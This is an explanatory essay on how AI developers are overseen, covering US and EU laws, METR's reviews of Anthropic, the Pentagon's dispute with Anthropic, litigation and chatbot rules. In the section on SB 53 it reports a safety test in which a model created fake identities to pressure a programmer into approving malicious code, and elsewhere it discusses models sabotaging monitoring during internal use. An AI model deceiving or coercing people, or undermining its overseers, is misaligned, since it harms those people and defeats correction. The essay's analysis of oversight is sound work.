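Universities are mostly far below today's thresholds. A laboratory that ran 64 H100s for a month would perform about 6.6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold of 10^25. But if legislators lowered that threshold sixfold every year to keep up with efficiency gains, it would reach 4.6 × 10^22 after three years and cover the laboratory. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such controls. If legislators follow that advice, some models outside the rules will eventually be as capable as the ones the rules were written for.

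## Oversight through duties on AI developers

Chip controls limit how much computing power a company has. Laws passed by the European Union, California and New York instead place duties on AI developers, such as testing models, publishing the results and reporting accidents. Each law uses computing thresholds, revenue or both to single out the biggest developers.

A developer trains a large model for weeks or months, lets its own staff use it, releases it to customers and then keeps updating it. Most legal duties begin at or shortly before release, so they don't apply for much of the time when only staff can use the model. This gap matters more now that developers use AI to help build AI.

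### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026, when it gained the power to investigate companies, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must document how it works. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that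 they will reach it, so the Commission may hear about a model before training ends.

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to test it and require the developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn, though developers don't need its approval to release one. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

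The office may not have enough people to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the research group Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to the European Commission, the EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

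### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that sets out which capabilities they would consider dangerous and what they would do about them. They must review it every year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses and limits, with a summary of their risk assessments and of any outside involvement, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

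Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that losing control of a model counts if it causes injury or major property damage, so near misses may go unreported. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, so California's definition might not cover a case like this.

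New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March. The act now resembles California's law and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold for its main duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that legislators cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations.

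New York sets up a dedicated office, which developers pay for through fees. The office can write further rules, including reporting requirements. But legislators dropped a plan to make developers hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

| | Documents | Inspection | Maximum fine | Stopping a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
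| EU AI Act | Can demand them | Can test the model | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Can have a model withdrawn |
| SB 53 | Receives set reports | No power to test | $1 million per violation | No power |
| RAISE Act | Receives set reports, can require more | No power to test | $1 million, then $3 million | No power |

Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter, so the states' fines alone won't change its plans. The state laws depend more on publicity. SB 53 also forbids developers to lie about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their own frameworks, which makes it harder for them to quietly abandon a published promise.

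The federal government has tried to block state laws like these. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president can't repeal a state law, so the agencies have to win in court or Congress has to override the state laws. Congress hadn't overridden them by early December 2026.

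### The federal bills

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In October 2026 Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

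Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. They would have to report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the results. Company auditors are paid in a similar way, which has a known weakness in that a client who dislikes one auditor's findings can hire another the next year.

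Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, according to 陈 (2026) in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an analysis by a Chinese business publication. No other agency could halt a frontier model on its own. According to the same analysis, no publicly known AI accident would have met the draft's threshold.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. States can now pass their own laws and federal agencies can try using the powers they already have, but the draft would remove some of those options. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways but doubts that it would be better than no federal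 law, because it would override so much state law.

Anthropic defended the draft as a set of sensible policies it had promoted openly since June. It later called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

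Requiring a judge's approval is the easiest part of the draft to defend, because it would give developers the hearing that game makers didn't get from the card networks and make it harder for officials to block a model for political reasons. The high threshold is harder to justify, because evaluators can rarely show that a disaster is imminent. The draft also leaves out automated AI research as a ground for stopping a model, although Anthropic's own proposals in June had listed it as a risk.

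Neither bill has become law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

### Models used only inside the company

In July 2026, customers couldn't use Anthropic's most capable model, which its *Risk Report* (2026) calls Model 2. A developer's staff may use such a model to write code and run experiments, which gives it access to the systems that will produce its successor. A badly behaved model could plant flaws in those systems or weaken the company's monitoring before anyone outside the company knew the model existed.

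The AI Act largely doesn't cover this stage, because its duties mostly apply only when a company offers a model in the EU. Its preamble exempts a model that a company develops and uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue over whether a model that helps build the next product is essential to it.

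SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Incident reports must state whether internal use was involved, according to the statute text published by CounselStack.

But California's law leaves the details to each company's framework. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, the safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic's compliance framework for containing no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the omission as necessary for flexibility. Wanting flexibility is reasonable while the technology is changing so fast, but it means the company can follow its framework without committing to much.

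Outside reviewers have started to assess companies' internal use of AI anyway. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit, assess the risks from AI agents they use internally. Later, METR and the research group Redwood Research found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

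### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a summary of a staff survey. METR expected the company to revise the public version.

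In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the danger of models acting against their developer's wishes. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but they called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

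METR had much better access for its next assessment. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

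The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

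METR also compared Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from figures in the private account that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate for that indicator, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

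A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what its current models had done.

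Readers can't check METR's main conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and a safety review that sped up the whole industry would defeat its purpose. But METR had the right to say that the redactions mattered, so readers know roughly what is missing, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

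The access also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. The company could decline requests, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw a risk that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. The EU's AI Office doesn't need an invitation from a company, and it could read commercially sensitive evidence without publishing it.

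METR's work took about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it at five companies four times a year would take 550 person-weeks, or about 12 full-time staff, although that would cover only one kind of risk. An agency could afford that many staff, but it would have to find people who can interpret a laboratory's internal data and would accept a government salary.

### The duties on the four criteria

Duties on developers do well on the first criterion because they apply to few firms. According to the Chinese analysis of Anthropic's proposals, only five American companies are big enough to be covered: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The duties differ more from one another on the other three criteria.

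| | Visibility | Cost of going around | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Text is public, practice mostly hidden | Low, since the company writes it | Can apply during development |
| Report at release | Public | Low, by keeping the model in-house | After training |
| Incident report | Only what the company finds and reports | Low unless an insider speaks up | After something goes wrong |
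| Summary of internal-use risk | Seen by the state only | Low, since the company does the assessment | Before release |
| EU access for testing | High, with enough expert staff | High, by giving up the EU market | Mostly after release |

Developers can meet most of these duties without changing much, just as federal agencies complied with GOSIP by buying OSI software they never used. The main exception is the EU's access to models, but it usually comes late. An inspector who could examine models during internal use would see more, and sooner, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that this is practical.

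### Early rules or a more resilient society

The case for acting early rests partly on Collingridge's dilemma. Outside inspection would be harder to add after companies had built their research around AI that nobody else can examine. METR's finding makes the problem more urgent, since a company that improves its models twice as fast leaves regulators half as long to react to each advance. Reporting duties are also easy to reverse. If they prove useless, a legislature can drop them without anyone having to redesign a product.

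Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on preparing society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. This could mean fixing software faster, or making sure hospitals can treat patients while their computers are down.

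Resilience also protects against AI models that duties on five American companies don't reach. A hospital with good backups is safer whether the attacker uses Claude, a downloaded Chinese model or no AI at all. Resilience also works when regulators have misjudged which danger comes next.

The two sides disagree mainly about speed. Kapoor and his colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate fits this view, because it covers only well-specified tasks. If the gap remains, institutions may have years to adapt. If AI starts improving as fast at open-ended research as it does on tasks with checkable answers, hospitals and governments that take years to replace a computer system won't keep up, and rules that slow or stop a release will matter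 more.

Until that is clearer, there is a good case for requiring reports and inspections while holding in reserve stronger powers to stop a model. Resilience depends on some of the same information, since a hospital can't prepare for a kind of attack that only a developer's staff have seen. California's incident reports could provide warnings of such attacks, but they are exempt from the state's public records law, so the state's emergency office would have to pass the warnings on.

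## Oversight through purchasing, stock markets and rules on revenue

A government that hasn't passed an AI law can still put conditions in its contracts. Investors, insurers and courts also affect what AI companies earn and lose, and a few states now restrict some ways of making money from chatbots.

### Federal contract rules for AI

The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for US agencies, issued its main rules on AI contracts in April 2025. Vendors can't train their commercial models on an agency's private data without its explicit consent. Agencies must negotiate terms that let them move to another supplier. Under a companion memo, they must test "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets benefits, before using it.

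In July 2025 President Trump issued an order on "woke AI" that required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to keep out. Under guidance from that December, agencies ask vendors for their usage policy, a summary of how the model works, and a way for users to report bad answers. Vendors can reuse those documents for other customers, much as computer makers could sell their COBOL compilers to banks.

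The April 2025 memos exclude national security systems, for which the Pentagon sets its own terms. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

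That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI would make possible. The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model that the Pentagon had already installed.

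On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and on March 3 formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9. It filed in separate courts because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

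| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (September 25) |

Lin, the judge in California, found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing the department, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She also found that § 3252 did not apply, since nobody had shown that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin also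 blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Weinger (2026) expected the government to appeal.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It upheld the designation in September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion, in which he wrote that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." On this reading, a company can "manipulate" its product even if its intentions are good. Anthropic can't alter a model once it is installed, but the Pentagon will want newer models,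 and Anthropic's training determines what those will refuse to do.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority could point to more than one occasion when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael took this as a sign that the company might cut off its software, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

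Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought words like "sabotage" showed that Congress meant deliberate deception, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. The technology trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar argument in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It describes the law as a protection against foreign espionage that the court has made potentially coercive.

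The two rulings interpret different laws, so both readings can be right, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's view of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it was retaliating for speech, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was responding to a company's refusal of an essential contract term.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20 Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's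 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

For now, the Pentagon may insist on "any lawful use" and refuse to buy from anyone who won't accept it. Lin agreed that it could choose its suppliers. Under the 2018 law, it may also keep Claude out of its own systems, including parts supplied by contractors, but Lin's ruling stops it from forbidding those contractors to use Claude for unrelated business. Some may give up Claude anyway. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

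The Pentagon had a good reason not to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, because a commander can't plan around software that might refuse an order. That supports choosing another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many. It is a much weaker argument that Anthropic was a security threat, especially since the government later discussed using the company's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

### A small customer with large suppliers

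Before 1960, when government paid for about three-quarters of computing, IBM could hardly have turned down a condition that the Air Force cared about. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 13 hours of revenue at the company's third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year.

The threat to Anthropic's other customers mattered far more. The company told Lin's court that enforcing the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times what the agreement paid in a year. The government offered no evidence against the company's estimate. The Pentagon buys from so many companies that it can put pressure on a supplier through them, even when its own orders from that supplier are small. Card networks have similar power over a game shop because the shop's other customers also pay by card.

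Competition among AI developers also helps a small buyer. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, according to a press report that Lin describes. If several companies sell similar models, the Pentagon needs only one to accept its terms. A safety limit in one developer's contract therefore does little to restrain the military unless the other developers keep it too or Congress makes it law.

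### What investors get to know

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. A company that does this in the United States has to disclose its finances, who controls it, and the main risks to investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company over a false or misleading statement in the filing without proving that it meant to deceive them. That gives the company's lawyers a strong reason to check any claim about safety.

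An October 2026 Fortune article on Anthropic's dual-class shares reported that the filing showed outside shareholders will have almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that control. It ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three of the founders in it for 90 days.

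If every other shareholder voted for an outside safety audit, the founders could still defeat it by 50.1% to 49.9%. They could also defeat a demand to release models faster. The arrangement protects the company's safety policies from impatient investors but makes those policies depend on the founders and trustees.

In November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to the same filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Investors need such information because the threshold may affect how fast the company can release products, and the public can read it too.

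Securities law doesn't require a company to publish everything it knows about a danger. The usual test is whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important, so harm to other people counts only if it could also cost the company money. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that a company doesn't violate the main antifraud rule by staying silent, unless its silence makes something else it said misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission can hold up a share sale until the disclosures are adequate, but it can't require the company to make its AI model safer.

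The commission's first AI cases also concerned exaggerated claims about AI rather than its dangers. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had falsely claimed to use AI.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Courts can order an AI company to pay for harm even where no AI law applies. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of Character.AI's chatbots. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of the case proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

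A developer's customer may have to pay instead. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had given him wrong information about a discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The largest payment so far concerned how Anthropic obtained its training data. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and to destroy those copies. The sum is 1,500 times the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53, but Anthropic would earn it in about eight days at its current pace.

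A new EU directive will make it easier for victims in Europe to sue over harm caused by software, including AI, by treating it as a product. For products sold from December 9, 2026, an injured person will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove that a defect caused the harm, a court can presume it. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not every kind of loss that a chatbot might cause.

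Insurance can turn the risk of a lawsuit into a yearly price. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of having to pay a $50 million claim. An insurer needs to charge at least 1% × $50 million = $500,000 a year to cover it. If a test finds faults and fixing them halves the chance, the price can fall by $250,000, so the test is worth buying if it costs less than that. American insurers did something similar for electricity in the 1890s, when they backed a laboratory, later named Underwriters Laboratories, to test wiring and appliances for fire risk.

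AI insurance is still at an early stage. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers cover tied to its own safety standard for AI agents. But many insurers would rather avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. A company that can't get cover has some reason to be careful, but no insurer is checking its work.

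Catastrophes are harder to insure because insurers have no past cases to price them from. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the real figure was much lower. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let a court stop a model at a threshold of $1 billion in damage, more than three times the reported maximum cover. A developer also can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters the worst risks less than ordinary ones.

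### Rules on chatbot advertising

Few laws deal specifically with advertising in chatbots. Utah has had one since May 2025, but it covers only mental health chatbots. Their makers must clearly label any advertisement and can't choose ads based on what a person has told the chatbot. If that second rule applied to general chatbots, it would prohibit the way ChatGPT picks ads.

Elsewhere, older rules apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against an ad that misleads people into thinking it isn't an ad. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label ads and bans platforms from profiling minors for advertising. But the act defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' material to the public, and a chatbot that answers one person in private doesn't clearly fit that definition.

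There is no good evidence yet that any of these laws has changed a major chatbot's ads. OpenAI's decisions to label ads and keep them away from minors are consistent with the older rules, but the company presents them as its own policy and has already loosened its restrictions on health and finance ads.

### Rules on companion chatbots

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to tell people that they are talking to a machine. New York requires a reminder every three hours, and California requires the same for users the company knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. California also requires companies to take steps to avoid showing these minors sexual images.

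California also lets people sue for $1,000 per violation, or for their actual losses if those are higher. If a company breaks the rules once for each of 10,000 children, it could owe $10 million. SB 53 gives individuals no comparable right to sue.

Neither law does much about the incentive to prolong use. A conversation can last two hours and fifty minutes without a repeat reminder, and the chatbot can still make a user feel guilty for leaving. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines also use, but legislators removed the ban.

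The best evidence of a changed product is Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for under-18s. The company announced this on October 29, 2025, 16 days after California's governor signed SB 243, and mentioned questions from regulators. But the law didn't require such a ban and wasn't yet in force, and the families' lawsuits were already in court. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. In both cases the lawsuits probably mattered at least as much as legislation.

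Italy offers a clearer example of a regulator changing a product. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, partly because the app didn't check users' ages. The developer then added an age check. The authority later found the check inadequate and fined the developer €5 million in 2025.

### Age checks in app stores

Apple and Google run the stores where most people get their phone apps, so a rule for these two companies could cover thousands of chatbots. Utah passed the first such law in March 2025, and Texas followed two months later. The Texas law would require stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor could download an app.

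Apple prepared to apply the Texas rules to new accounts from January 1, 2026. In late December a federal judge temporarily blocked the law, comparing it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door, and Apple paused its plans. Apple's response shows how quickly app store rules, and court orders blocking them, can affect a product.

California chose a milder version, due to take effect in January 2027. The person who sets up a phone or computer will enter the user's age, and the device will send apps the user's age group. Nobody has to show identification, so the system protects privacy better but relies on honesty. A teenager can also avoid an app store's check by opening the chatbot in a browser.

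### Money as political pressure

Some people would object to using any of these methods for safety because governments can just as easily use them for politics. In the Pentagon's case, the government used its spending to try to get two safety limits removed, and a federal judge found that it was also punishing a critic. A different administration could rewrite the rule on "woke AI" to favor its own views. Rules on what chatbots may tell children could also block information about sex or religion that some officials dislike.

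One reply is that legislation also reflects politics, and that purchasing rules at least leave companies free to sell to someone else. The second point is true of OMB's rules, which a company can escape by not selling to the government, but not when the government also threatens the company's other customers.

Stricter procedures would help more than giving up these methods. Lin ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to answer before the government acted, but the D.C. Circuit accepted a hearing afterwards. California's law on companion chatbots was public before it took effect, and it applies to every company that offers one, regardless of what its executives have said about the governor.

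General rules aren't enough by themselves, though. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" also applied to every AI supplier, and it would have led to an ordinary contract dispute if the only penalty had been losing the contract. If the September ruling stands, the next developer that wants to keep a safety limit may have to consider its sales to every military contractor as well as to the Pentagon.
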